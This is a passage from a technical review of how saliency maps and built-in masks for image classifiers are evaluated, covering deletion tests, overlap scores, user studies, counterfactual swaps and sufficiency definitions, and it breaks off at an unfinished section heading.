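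Comparing class-specific maps such as Grad-CAM's with plain attention maps can also mislead, because plain attention maps are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific methods over all classes, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from using class information, although the averaging may also have damaged the map in other ways.

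They recommend using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific and general maps separately, and testing maps numerically before interpreting them clinically. They also advise against judging a map by whether it looks medically plausible. All of this comes from one task and one moderately accurate model, so the general warnings are more likely to apply to other models than the ranking of methods is.

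### SANM's scores

Formby and colleagues tested SANM on 500 ImageNet pictures. They compared the pixel order from its mask with the order from occlusion, which slides a patch across the picture and records how much the score drops at each place. They tested both orders on the same predictor in its full-picture mode, with SANM's matched noise as the fill.

| Order of pixels | Insertion area, % | Deletion area, % |
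|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 57.20 | 18.66 |
| SANM's mask | 57.46 | 16.01 |

The mask does better on both tests, by 0.26 points at insertion and 2.65 at deletion. Formby and colleagues give no error bars, but with 500 pictures, a lead of 0.26 points is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level only if the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of less than about 3 points across pictures. That is implausibly small for areas that can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, so the insertion result is best read as a tie. For the deletion lead, the limit is about 30 points, so that lead is probably real.

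The curves also cross. Occlusion is ahead for roughly the first 20% of the pixels in both tests, the range that matters most for a claim about a small region. The mask's insertion curve levels off once about half of the pixels are visible, which matches the mask's average value. This suggests that the half of the image ranked highest by the mask is enough for most of the model's confidence. Formby and colleagues take the plateau as evidence that the mask is faithful, but it is a much weaker result than finding a small sufficient region.

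The noise fill is more appropriate here than in most studies because the predictor was trained with it. But during training, the noise filled the areas that SANM's selector hides, so images masked by SANM resemble the training images more than images masked by occlusion do. This may raise SANM's insertion score. Occlusion is also the only competitor, and a random order or a mask moved to another place would have been useful controls.

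The test can detect large failures. On CIFAR-100, removing the sparsity penalty made the masks almost uniformly white, and the insertion area fell from 61.06% to 27.35%. This doesn't show that the test can detect meaningful differences of a fraction of a point.

### One picture and the average

If covering the highlighted region of a single picture changes the classifier's label, the region was necessary for that label relative to the fill used. But the classifier may be reacting to the hole itself rather than to the loss of what was there. An experimenter can check this by making a hole of the same shape elsewhere in the picture and by trying other fills. If a picture of a mallard loses its label only when the hole covers the head, and does so with every fill tried, a reaction to the hole itself is an unlikely explanation.

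A label that stays the same when only the highlighted pixels are visible is often better evidence than a label that changes. With a thousand classes, a classifier may well label a strange-looking masked image "crossword puzzle", but it would rarely return the original label, such as "mallard", by accident. If the label stays the same, the visible region is sufficient for it, given the fill used for the hidden pixels. This reasoning is much weaker with two classes, as on Waterbirds, because even a meaningless image gets one of the two labels. It also fails if a search has tuned the mask to the network or if the predictor has learned to infer the label from the mask's shape.

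Average scores compare methods but give little information about any one map. SANM leads occlusion by an average of 2.65 points on deletion. If that lead were normally distributed across pictures with a standard deviation of 15 points, SANM's mask would do worse than occlusion on about 43% of them, and the average would not show which ones. ROAR cannot assess a single picture because it produces one accuracy figure for a whole dataset, measured on a new network. ROAD can produce a curve for one picture using the original network, but the evidence for it is about how consistently it ranks methods over many pictures.

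## Does a map that matches the object, or that people prefer, show what the model uses?

Deletion tests take many runs of the classifier, and their results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. It is easier to compare a map with an outline of the object, or to ask people which of two maps looks better. Alshami and colleagues did both to support their claims about AIM.

### The energy pointing game

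Let H be a heatmap without negative values, and let M be 1 on the labelled object and 0 elsewhere. The energy pointing game gives the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the object:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}}.$$

Suppose the values of a heatmap add up to 50, with 35 on the mallard, 12 on the water and 3 on the sky. The score is the mallard's share of the total, 35/50, or 0.70. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 0.15 if the mallard filled 15% of the picture, so large objects get high scores more easily.

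The formula contains the heatmap and the outline but not the classifier. Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water. A faithful heatmap might put 46 of its 50 units on the lake and 4 on the mallard, for a score of 0.08. A drawing program that coloured in the mallard's outline would score 1.00 without using the classifier at all. The score therefore measures plausibility. A low score can mean that the classifier relies on the background, or that the heatmap misrepresents a classifier that relies on the bird.

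### AIM's scores and AIM's accuracy

Alshami and colleagues treat high scores as evidence that a network uses genuine features, and they write that wrong masks would produce both low scores and lower accuracy. We can check this against their own results below. Each cell gives accuracy (worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds), followed by the energy pointing game score, both in per cent.

| Network | Waterbirds-100% | Waterbirds-95% | TravelingBirds | 200 bird species |
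|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6 / 57.2 | 81.6 / 68.3 | 59.5 / 74.4 | 87.9 / 68.3 |
| AIM[1, 25%] | 73.6 / 60.1 | 91.2 / 77.1 | 77.1 / 79.0 | 88.6 / 76.8 |
| AIM[1, 35%] | 77.1 / 57.2 | 90.7 / 63.0 | 71.5 / 72.6 | 88.2 / 55.0 |
| AIM[2, 25%] | 74.0 / 58.0 | 92.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 85.0 | 87.8 / 75.2 |
| AIM[2, 35%] | 78.1 / 68.5 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 71.0 / 77.7 | 88.5 / 62.5 |

Both numbers rise in ten of the sixteen comparisons with the plain network. AIM[1, 35%] is an exception on every dataset. On Waterbirds-100%, it nearly doubles the worst-group accuracy, from 39.6% to 77.1%, while the score stays at 57.2. On the 200 bird species, its score drops by 13 points while its accuracy barely changes. The paper's text gives a gain in score of about 30% on Waterbirds-100%, but the largest gain in the table is 11.3 points, or 20% of the plain network's score.

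Raising AIM[1]'s target mask area from 10% to 40% on Waterbirds-95% barely changed its accuracy but halved the score, from 84.3 to 41.7. With the 40% target, the score was 22 points lower than the plain network's, and the accuracy was 11 points higher.

Mask size alone may explain part of this. A Grad-CAM heatmap computed from AIM's masked features is zero at any position that every mask hides. Suppose the bird fills 15% of the picture, the mask keeps all of it, and the heat is even across the area the mask keeps. A mask that keeps 25% of the picture then scores 15/25, or 0.60, and one that keeps 40% scores 15/40, or 0.375. The larger mask would score lower even if the classifier took the same evidence from the bird in both cases.

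The score can also change when the settings stay the same. On Waterbirds-95%, AIM[2, 35%] scores 71.7 in the main results and 45.8 in the experiment on target areas, though its worst-group accuracy is similar in both (92.3% and 92.6%).

These scores come from Grad-CAM heatmaps, so they do not directly measure AIM's masks, which are supposed to make it interpretable. The scores also depend on the heatmap method. For the plain ConvNeXt-tiny on Waterbirds-95%, the score is 68.3 with Grad-CAM, 46.2 with Guided Grad-CAM and 31.3 with guided backpropagation. AIM[2, 25%] scores higher with all three, but its lead ranges from 7 to 31 points, and the two guided methods failed the weight-randomisation test in 2018. A more direct measure would be the share of the mask's kept cells that lie on the bird, which requires no heatmap.

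### When overlap does follow the bias

Overlap can be informative when everything except the training data stays the same. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the birds appeared on their usual background. They trained 20 networks for each version and compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps with the birds' outlines. If Ĥ and M̂ are the heatmap and the outline, each scaled to add up to one, their score is

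$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \hat H_{ij}\,\hat M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\hat H_{ij}+\hat M_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}.$$

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. Unlike the energy pointing game, it is also lower for a heatmap that covers only part of the bird. In a picture of four cells with the bird in two of them, a heatmap entirely on one bird cell scores 0.8, and so does a heatmap spread evenly over all four. The energy pointing game gives the first heatmap 1.0 and the second 0.5.

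As the bias grew from 50% to 100%, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. Serianni and colleagues write that the two declines match almost exactly in proportion, but the score lost 42% of its value and the accuracy lost 74%. A falling score still accompanied a growing reliance on backgrounds here, because the networks shared one architecture and one heatmap method. Comparing AIM with a plain network also changes the architecture, and therefore the features used to make the heatmap.

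### Training a map to match the object

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, measured overlap and faithfulness separately. Their method uses outlines of the objects during training. If α is the average Grad-CAM value on the object and β the average value outside it, CAMAL minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha),$$

where the first term is the usual classification error. A heatmap that averages 0.2 on a cat and 0.3 around it adds 0.1λ to the loss, and one that averages 0.8 and 0.1 subtracts 0.7λ.

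The CAMAL experiments covered six types of network and three datasets of breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Overlap was the area shared by the heatmap and the object, divided by their combined area. The faithfulness tests removed and inserted pixels in the heatmap's order, with zero as the fill. Averaged over the 18 combinations of network and dataset, CAMAL raised overlap from 7% with plain training to 61%, but improved faithfulness only modestly. The area under the removal curve (lower is better) fell by 13.6%, and the area under the insertion curve (higher is better) rose by 6.4%.

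The paper's abstract instead emphasises a gain of over 35%, which comes from comparing CAMAL with networks whose heatmaps were trained to match regions suggested by CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. CAMAL's removal area was 39% lower than theirs, and its insertion area was 35.3% higher. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the CLIP-guided networks had a removal area about 1.4 times that of plain training, so they were a weak baseline. They were still about as accurate as CAMAL, which was more accurate in only half of the combinations, even though their overlap was 2% to 13%, compared with 34% to 81% for CAMAL.

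Song and colleagues found that removal tests favour compact regions. CAMAL's heatmaps are compact and fill the object, so some of the remaining gain in faithfulness could come from their shape. Hundal and colleagues' comparison of training methods does not rule this out.

Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026), in *CanopyFormer*, did include random removal as a comparison, and found that it affected the model more than removing the most attended regions. They trained a transformer to mark forest in aerial photographs and added a loss that pulled its attention map towards the true forest area. The share of the forest that the map covered rose from 3% to 75%, while accuracy fell slightly. They then divided each of 766 test pictures into 64 patches and removed 16 of them. Removing the most attended patches lowered the model's forest score by 12.1%, compared with 33.0% for random patches.

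The training therefore produced a map that looked right but ranked patches worse than chance. Fernando and colleagues suggest that the map favours the interior of the canopy, where neighbouring patches support the same prediction, so removing a few has little effect. They have not tested this, and the removal experiment used one training run per model. Marking all the forest in a photograph is also a different task from choosing a single label. But the experiment shows that a network can satisfy a loss on its map without depending on the places the map highlights.

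### What people prefer

In AIM's user study, 107 people each compared 25 pairs of Grad-CAM heatmaps for pictures from Waterbirds-100%. Each pair had one heatmap from the plain ConvNeXt-tiny and one from AIM, in random positions. Participants chose AIM's in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons. The significance test treats these choices as independent, although they concern only 100 pictures. Still, a preference this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance even in 100 independent choices.

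People had to choose which heatmap "more accurately and clearly focuses on the main object in the image", so they were in effect estimating the energy pointing game score by eye. They did not have to work out what either network would predict, and they did not see AIM's masks.

The heatmap that people liked less may well have been the right one for the plain network. In the paper's example trial, the plain network's heatmap highlights the forest behind a waterbird. This network misclassifies 60% of its worst group, so it probably uses the forest, and a heatmap that hid this would be worse. The preference would be a reason to choose AIM's classifier if other tests had already shown both heatmaps to be faithful. Like the radiologists' ranking of REAL-X's pixels, it is evidence about plausibility.

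Ratings of understanding have a similar weakness. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students used a five-point scale to rate whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure whether people feel they understand the decision, but testing their actual understanding requires a task with right and wrong answers.

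### What people learn

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of this kind, each with 50 online participants. In one task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four unnamed candidate classes and tried to pick either the correct class or the one the model had chosen. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM in per cent. Guessing would give 25% in the last two rows.

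| Task | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Found the correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Found the model's choice | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

When the model misclassified a bird, participants could still use the heatmaps to identify the class the model had chosen more than half of the time. But they believed about two thirds of the wrong predictions. Their confidence also had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap overlapped the object, whether Kim and colleagues measured this with the energy pointing game or with two other scores. Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate.

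*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE gets unreliable answers because it asks people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This objection applies less to the task of choosing among four classes, where each answer is either right or wrong.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn a model's rule and apply it without help. The 1,150 participants studied pictures with the model's predictions, five at a time, and then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Some also had heatmaps while studying, but nobody had them during the test, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answers. A control group studied heatmaps unrelated to the model.

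The three tasks used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, one that distinguished two families of leaves with similar outlines, and one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, half of the pictures were ones the model got wrong, so knowing the animals did not help participants predict its answers. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly after their last study session.

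| Heatmap while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |

Across all sessions, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion clearly helped people predict the husky model. SmoothGrad, plain gradients and integrated gradients also helped with the leaves, but less so. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Better scores on the deletion test did not go with more useful heatmaps, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative.

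The husky result is the best evidence here that people can learn something true about a model from heatmaps, but those participants only had to predict the model's behavior. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious cue, and only half of the participants knew this was possible.

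The median rating for the faulty classifiers was 4 without explanations. With SmoothGrad heatmaps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned. The heatmaps made participants more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. The only median below 3 came from participants who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests a model for a named concept, such as stripes.

The same paper also explains why people may be right to doubt a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues trained some networks to rely on a text tag in the picture and others to ignore it, then confirmed the difference by checking whether adding the tag changed the label. They compared each network's heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For plain gradients on dog pictures, the similarity was 0.71 in the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 in the one that ignored it. A heatmap that highlighted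 the tag was therefore no evidence that the network used it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues, using its own score, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

Most of these studies compare methods that differ in sharpness and complexity as well as faithfulness. To isolate faithfulness, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated time-series classifier whose exact rule was known. Its inputs were curves, so participants could not rely on their knowledge of animals. The study assigned 200 people to highlights that overlapped the decisive part of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, each person predicted the classifier's output in 20 more.

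Participants' predictions were worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small gains in faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users, though the study does not show where the threshold lies. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct. Relying on such ratings is therefore a problem, because users of a real classifier can't check whether its maps are correct.

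### Where, not what

Colin and colleagues think that heatmaps failed on the fox task because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a heatmap highlights an animal's ear, the network might be responding to the ear's pointed tip, its broad base or something else about it. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. There were only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain this result, but their explanation fits the successes too. Snow and a wolf are in different places, so a heatmap can show which one a model uses.

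Even a perfectly faithful mask shows only which pixels a classifier uses, not which properties of those pixels. Suppose one classifier recognises a mallard by the green of its head and another by the shape of its bill, and both masks show exactly the head. The head is sufficient and necessary for both, so deletion and insertion tests would give the same result for each. But only the first classifier would fail on a female mallard, whose head is brown. Early masking doesn't solve this, because it controls only which pixels the predictor receives.

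A mask on the bird can therefore hide a bias. Serianni and colleagues point out that birds on an unusual background might tend to be in flight. A network that had learned what folded wings look like could then misclassify these birds while relying only on their wings. Its heatmap would lie on the bird and score high on the energy pointing game. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a blurred background, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal this reliance. Even a heatmap that highlighted the background would not show whether the network used the blur or the scenery.

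Some newer methods also try to show what the highlighted regions represent. *ConEx* (2026) attaches concepts to these regions and illustrates each concept with ten typical images. In one of its user studies, which involved 58 participants in all, people looked at a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching set of images from five candidates. This tests whether people recognise the concept, but someone could match every set correctly and still be unable to predict how the classifier would label a new picture.

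## What evidence would show that a region is causally used?

To find out whether a classifier uses a region, an experimenter has to change the image and run the classifier again. Greying out the region is a poor test, because the grey patch may itself affect the output. Replacing real image content with other real content avoids much of this problem. For example, the experimenter can put the mallard in a forest, put a woodpecker on the mallard's lake, or apply the mallard's mask to a different photograph.

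### Changing what the mask hides

Suppose a model with a built-in mask labels a picture of a mallard on a lake "waterbird", and the mask shows the mallard. If the label stays the same when a forest replaces everything the mask hides, the visible region is sufficient for that label with that forest as the fill. If the label changes, the forest's pixels may have reached the predictor despite the mask, or the selector, which processes the whole picture, may have chosen a different mask.

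The experimenter can separate these effects by saving the masks for both pictures and running the predictor on all four combinations of picture and mask. The numbers below are invented probabilities for the label "waterbird".

| | Mask from the lake picture | Mask from the forest picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mallard on the lake | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Mallard in the forest | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Changing the background to a forest while keeping the original mask lowers the probability by 0.15, which is leakage through the mask. Recomputing the mask with the selector then lowers it by another 0.40. In the reverse order, the change of mask lowers the probability by 0.35 and the change of background lowers it by 0.20. Since the split depends on the order, all four numbers are worth reporting.

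For iFAM, the two numbers in the left column must be equal because the predictor never receives the hidden patches. Their equality is therefore no evidence about iFAM, and only rerunning the selector can reveal a problem. For AIM, the left column would measure how much information about the lake has entered the features at the mallard's position. For SANM, it would measure how much information gets through the dimmed pixels and the statistics of the noise.

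If the mask hides the mallard's tail, replacing the whole hidden area removes the tail too, and the odd-looking bird may change the prediction. Keeping the whole bird and replacing only the background gives a more natural picture, but it tests whether the background matters rather than whether the part the mask leaves visible is enough for the prediction.

### Changing what the mask shows

The opposite experiment keeps the lake and replaces the mallard with a woodpecker. If the label changes to "landbird", the content of the visible region affects the label. The "either" classifier, which needs only a waterbird or water to output "waterbird", would still do so because of the lake, so it fails this test even though it passes the background swap.

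A changed label does not by itself show that the edited region drove the original decision, because strong new evidence almost anywhere in the image can change the label. Pasting a gull into an empty sky might change the label from "landbird" to "waterbird", even if the sky played no part in the original decision. A necessary control is therefore to make a change of similar size outside the mask. A second control is to replace the highlighted mallard with a different mallard, which should not change the label. If the label does change, the classifier is probably reacting to the editing.

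Kelly and colleagues make small changes of this kind in medical images. They start from a scan that the classifier labels "no tumour" and find the most similar scan that it labels "tumour". They take the pixel values from a sufficient region of the second scan. They then place a small rectangle on the first scan and move the values inside it step by step towards those from the second, enlarging the rectangle if the label doesn't change. A doctor can choose where the rectangle goes.

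Using regions that were both sufficient and necessary, Kelly and colleagues changed the label of 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin pictures while staying within set limits on how different the new picture could look. Each success proves that the classifier responds to those values in that region, but not that the region was the reason for the original label. The altered scans need not look like real disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because an implausible change that produces "tumour" is the kind of fault they want to find.

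### Putting one picture's mask on another

A mask transplant fully separates a mask's shape from its content, which neither swap does. It applies the mask the selector chose for a mallard to a photograph of a woodpecker. If the predictor still outputs "waterbird", the label may have come from the mask's shape. For AIM, the experimenter would have to transplant the masks from all stages together.

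A mask borrowed from another picture will often miss part of the woodpecker, and the predictor may then fail because it receives too little of the bird. A fair comparison uses masks from both waterbird pictures and other landbird pictures, matched for size and position. If the predictor classifies 12% of woodpeckers as waterbirds under landbird masks and 40% under waterbird masks, most of the 28-point gap probably comes from the masks' shapes, because both sets of masks fit the woodpeckers about equally badly.

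Differently shaped masks still uncover different parts of the picture, so the predictor might be using the visible content rather than the mask's shape. Applying every mask to the same plain texture rules this out, because the visible content is then always the same. If the predictor can still recover the original labels, it must be using the shape. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and testing 400 masks gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A score near 50% is less conclusive, since the predictor might use the shape only when a bird is visible.

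Unlike EVAL-X, a transplant needs no second predictor. But if the mask's shape influences the prediction, a transplant can't show whether the shape acts as a code or the mask traces the bird's silhouette.

### Sufficient with which fillings?

One forest is only one filling. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish regions that are sufficient with a single fixed filling from two stricter kinds. Let (x_S; z) be the picture that has the pixels of x inside the region S and those of z everywhere else. Then S is

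$$\text{robustly sufficient if}\quad f(x_S; z) = f(x)\ \text{ for every } z \in B,$$

$$\text{probabilistically sufficient if}\quad \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[f(x_S; z) = f(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

B is the set of fillings the experimenter allows, D is a distribution to draw fillings from, and δ is the failure rate the experimenter will tolerate.

If B contains every possible picture, the robust version becomes what logicians call an abductive explanation. Kelly and Chockler prove that their causal definition, applied to all fillings, is equivalent to this kind of explanation. Small regions of a photograph will rarely pass such a strict test, because the fillings would include a larger bird of the other class beside the mallard and noise patterns designed to fool the network.

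To make this requirement manageable, Bassan and colleagues let each hidden value change by at most 0.12 in their image experiments. Changes this small cannot turn a lake into a forest, so a region can be robustly sufficient in their sense even if replacing the lake with a forest would change the label.

The probabilistic version depends just as much on D. The "both" classifier predicts "waterbird" only when it sees a waterbird and water. If the fillings were drawn to match the training waterbirds in Waterbirds-95%, about 95% of them would show water. With δ = 0.06, the bird alone would then count as sufficient, although the classifier is wrong about every waterbird in a forest. If half the fillings were land scenes, the prediction would stay the same only half the time. Detecting a spurious cue therefore requires fillings in which the cue is not correlated with the label.

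Checking one region by sampling takes little compute. If the label stays the same for 60 random fillings, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such fillings would change it, because a region with a 5% failure rate would pass all 60 only 4.6% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 fillings.

Finding the smallest sufficient region is much harder. Bassan and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete even with one fixed filling, and harder still for robust sufficiency. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the smallest size for every network. Practical searches therefore use shortcuts and may return larger regions than necessary.

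iFAM automatically meets the robust condition for every possible filling when its mask is held fixed. Certifying the whole model, including the selector, would require proving that the mask and label stay the same for every filling in B.

### Networks trained to name a sufficient region

Bassan and colleagues also train networks to produce sufficient regions themselves, a method they call sufficient subset training (SST). The network returns a label and a score for every pixel, and the pixels with scores of at least 0.5 form S. During training, the network runs a second time with everything outside S replaced. The loss is

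$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the first term is the usual classification error, the second penalises a second answer that differs from the first, and the third is the sum of the pixel scores, which keeps S small.

For the robust version, an attack chooses the replacement by searching within the 0.12 limit for values that would change the label. The table gives results for ImageNet, and its last column shows the share of pictures that kept their label under the attack while the region stayed fixed. The other three methods search for a region in an ordinarily trained network.

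| Method | Size of region | Time per picture | Label survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 20.29% | 118.6 s | 88.94% |
| SIS | 0.15% | 262.4 s | 77.32% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 78.97% | 266.5 s | 90.92% |
| SST | 0.46% | about 0.0001 s | 80.88% |

SST is impressively fast, and 0.46% of a 224-by-224 image is only about 230 pixels. These gains came with a 4.7-point drop in the network's ImageNet accuracy. The region wasn't robustly sufficient for almost a fifth of the images. For the rest, the failed attack is good evidence of robust sufficiency but doesn't prove it.

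The small limit on pixel changes also makes the region sizes hard to interpret. If a network's label stayed the same under small changes to all the pixels, even an empty region would pass the test. Training against attacks on the hidden pixels encourages this stability. A tiny region may therefore show that the network is stable, not that those 230 pixels matter much.

The size of the region needed varies greatly with how the other pixels are filled. On handwritten digits, SST needed 23.69% of the pixels when the rest were set to zero, but only 0.65%, about five pixels, when the rest were random. With those five pixels held fixed, the label stayed the same 99.11% of the time.

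The network could produce such a result by using the choice of pixels as a code for the digit. Many pixels near the border are black in almost every digit, so the network could select a different five of them for each digit, then classify the image by which five stayed black amid the random values. The paper's measures of size, time and faithfulness would not detect this, but a mask transplant could. The region also does not restrict the network's normal prediction, which comes from the full picture, as in SANM's unmasked pass.

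### Several regions may each be enough

A region that reproduces the label may be far smaller than one that accounts for the whole decision. Kelly and Chockler measured this with a search that ranks pixels by their influence and adds them one by one until a condition holds. Across three networks and three photo datasets, regions sufficient to reproduce the label covered about 4% of the picture on average. Regions that were also necessary and reproduced the original confidence covered about 53%. Ranking pixels with LIME or Grad-CAM instead gave similar sizes for these larger regions, 54% and 59% respectively. All of these searches were greedy, so smaller regions may exist.

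The label a classifier gives after a region is removed can show what that region contributed. When Kelly and Chockler removed the region around the muzzle of a colobus monkey, a ResNet-50 changed its label to "guenon", another monkey. The rest of the image was still enough for the model to choose a monkey, so the muzzle had determined which species it chose.

One reason for the gap between 4% and 53% is that a picture can contain several regions that are each sufficient for the label, which philosophers call overdetermination. Removing the label then requires damaging all of them. Kelly and Chockler prove that every region that is sufficient with all the allowed fillings overlaps every necessary region. If the two didn't overlap, removing the necessary region would leave the sufficient one intact and the label would stay, so the first region wouldn't be necessary. The proof requires sufficiency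 with many fillings, including partly hidden versions of the picture. It doesn't cover a region that is sufficient only against a grey background, such as the ladybug region whose label changed to "eft" when more of the photograph was visible.

Chockler and colleagues counted the non-overlapping sufficient regions for a ResNet-50 in each of 3,923 ImageNet pictures, stopping at ten regions per picture. The table gives the number of pictures.

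| Separate sufficient regions found | Same label, any confidence | Same label, at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2,052 |
| 2 | 688 | 1,216 |
| 3 | 1,048 | 489 |
| 4 | 974 | 135 |
| 5 or more | 880 | 31 |

If a region counts as sufficient at any confidence, 92% of the pictures have more than one sufficient region, and the average is 3.4 per picture. With the stricter threshold, 48% have more than one and the average is 1.7. The regions cover about 8% of a picture on average, and the search takes 15 seconds. ConvNeXt behaves much like ResNet-50, while the vision transformer has fewer separate regions.

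Other counts are lower. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports more than one region for about 30% of ImageNet pictures, even when two regions are allowed to share one of the 49 patches. Its coarser grid can miss small regions. Kelly and colleagues write that their brain scans and skin pictures do not have multiple regions, so the number of regions seems to depend on the kind of image as well as the network.

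For ordinary photographs, a single mask often correctly shows a region that is sufficient for the label but misses other sufficient regions. The simplest way to check is to hide the displayed region and run the model again. If the label stays the same, the caption should state that the region is sufficient but not the only one.

### Cues whose role is known

A mask is easier to judge when the experimenter already knows which region the network uses. Experimenters can try to arrange this by planting a cue in the training data, but the network may not learn to use the cue, so they have to confirm that it does before judging the mask, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their text tags.

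*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of computer-generated birds for such tests. Each of 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can leave out any of these parts. The 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is within the training distribution. If an incomplete bird fits several species, all of them count as correct during training.

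The species' designs determine which parts are enough to identify each one, but a network may use any set that works. Hesse and colleagues therefore remove the parts one at a time and record how far the class score falls. They compare this order of importance with the explanation's order:

$$\text{single deletion} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar\rho}{2}.$$

Here ρ̄ is the average rank correlation between the two orders. A score of 1 means the orders are identical, 0.5 means they are unrelated, and 0 means one is the reverse of the other. The preservation check is the share of pictures that keep their label when only the highlighted parts remain. The deletion check is the share whose label changes when those parts are removed. The distractibility score falls when an explanation highlights parts or background objects that hardly affect the class score.

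*SIC* (2025) reports results for four models with built-in explanations. ProtoPNet compares patches with stored patches from training pictures, and BagNet classifies small patches separately and adds up their scores. B-cos pushes its weights to align with the important parts of the input. SIC, the paper's own model, compares the picture with stored examples of each class.

| Model | Preservation | Deletion | Distractibility | Single deletion |
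|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| BagNet | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| B-cos | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| SIC | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

ProtoPNet does well on preservation and deletion, but its single-deletion score corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so the parts it ranks highest tend to matter least. Its low distractibility score suggests that it passes the other two checks by highlighting too much. If an explanation highlights the whole bird, the classifier will keep its label when only the highlighted parts remain and change it when they are removed. A sparse mask that covers too much would also pass, so both checks need a penalty for highlighting parts that don't affect the decision.

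BagNet's good result makes sense because it processes small patches independently, so a map of the patch scores closely matches its computation. But even its score of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.52. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method and found that all were weak at ranking the parts.

Recent papers use the benchmark regularly, among them *ConEx* and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reproduced one method's published single-deletion scores to within 0.005 on three networks, which suggests that the scores are reliable. It then tested whether attributions could predict the effects of two held-out kinds of intervention. Its own method reached correlations of about 0.45 on a ResNet-50, 0.29 on a VGG-16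 and 0.48 on a vision transformer. Even when the parts are clearly separate, the importance measured with one kind of change only partly predicts the effect of another.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) used FunnyBirds to judge the tests themselves. It compared several popular measures with the FunnyBirds scores and found that Average Drop, the fall in confidence when only the highlighted area remains visible, had the weakest correlation. *FunnyNodules* (2025) is a medical counterpart in which a known rule determines the label from the attributes of artificial lung nodules.

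The single-deletion test removes one part at a time, so it misses backup evidence, as in the "either" example. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats each part as acting separately. The birds are also much simpler than photographs, so a good score on them is encouraging but less informative than a bad one.

### Taking a part away from iFAM

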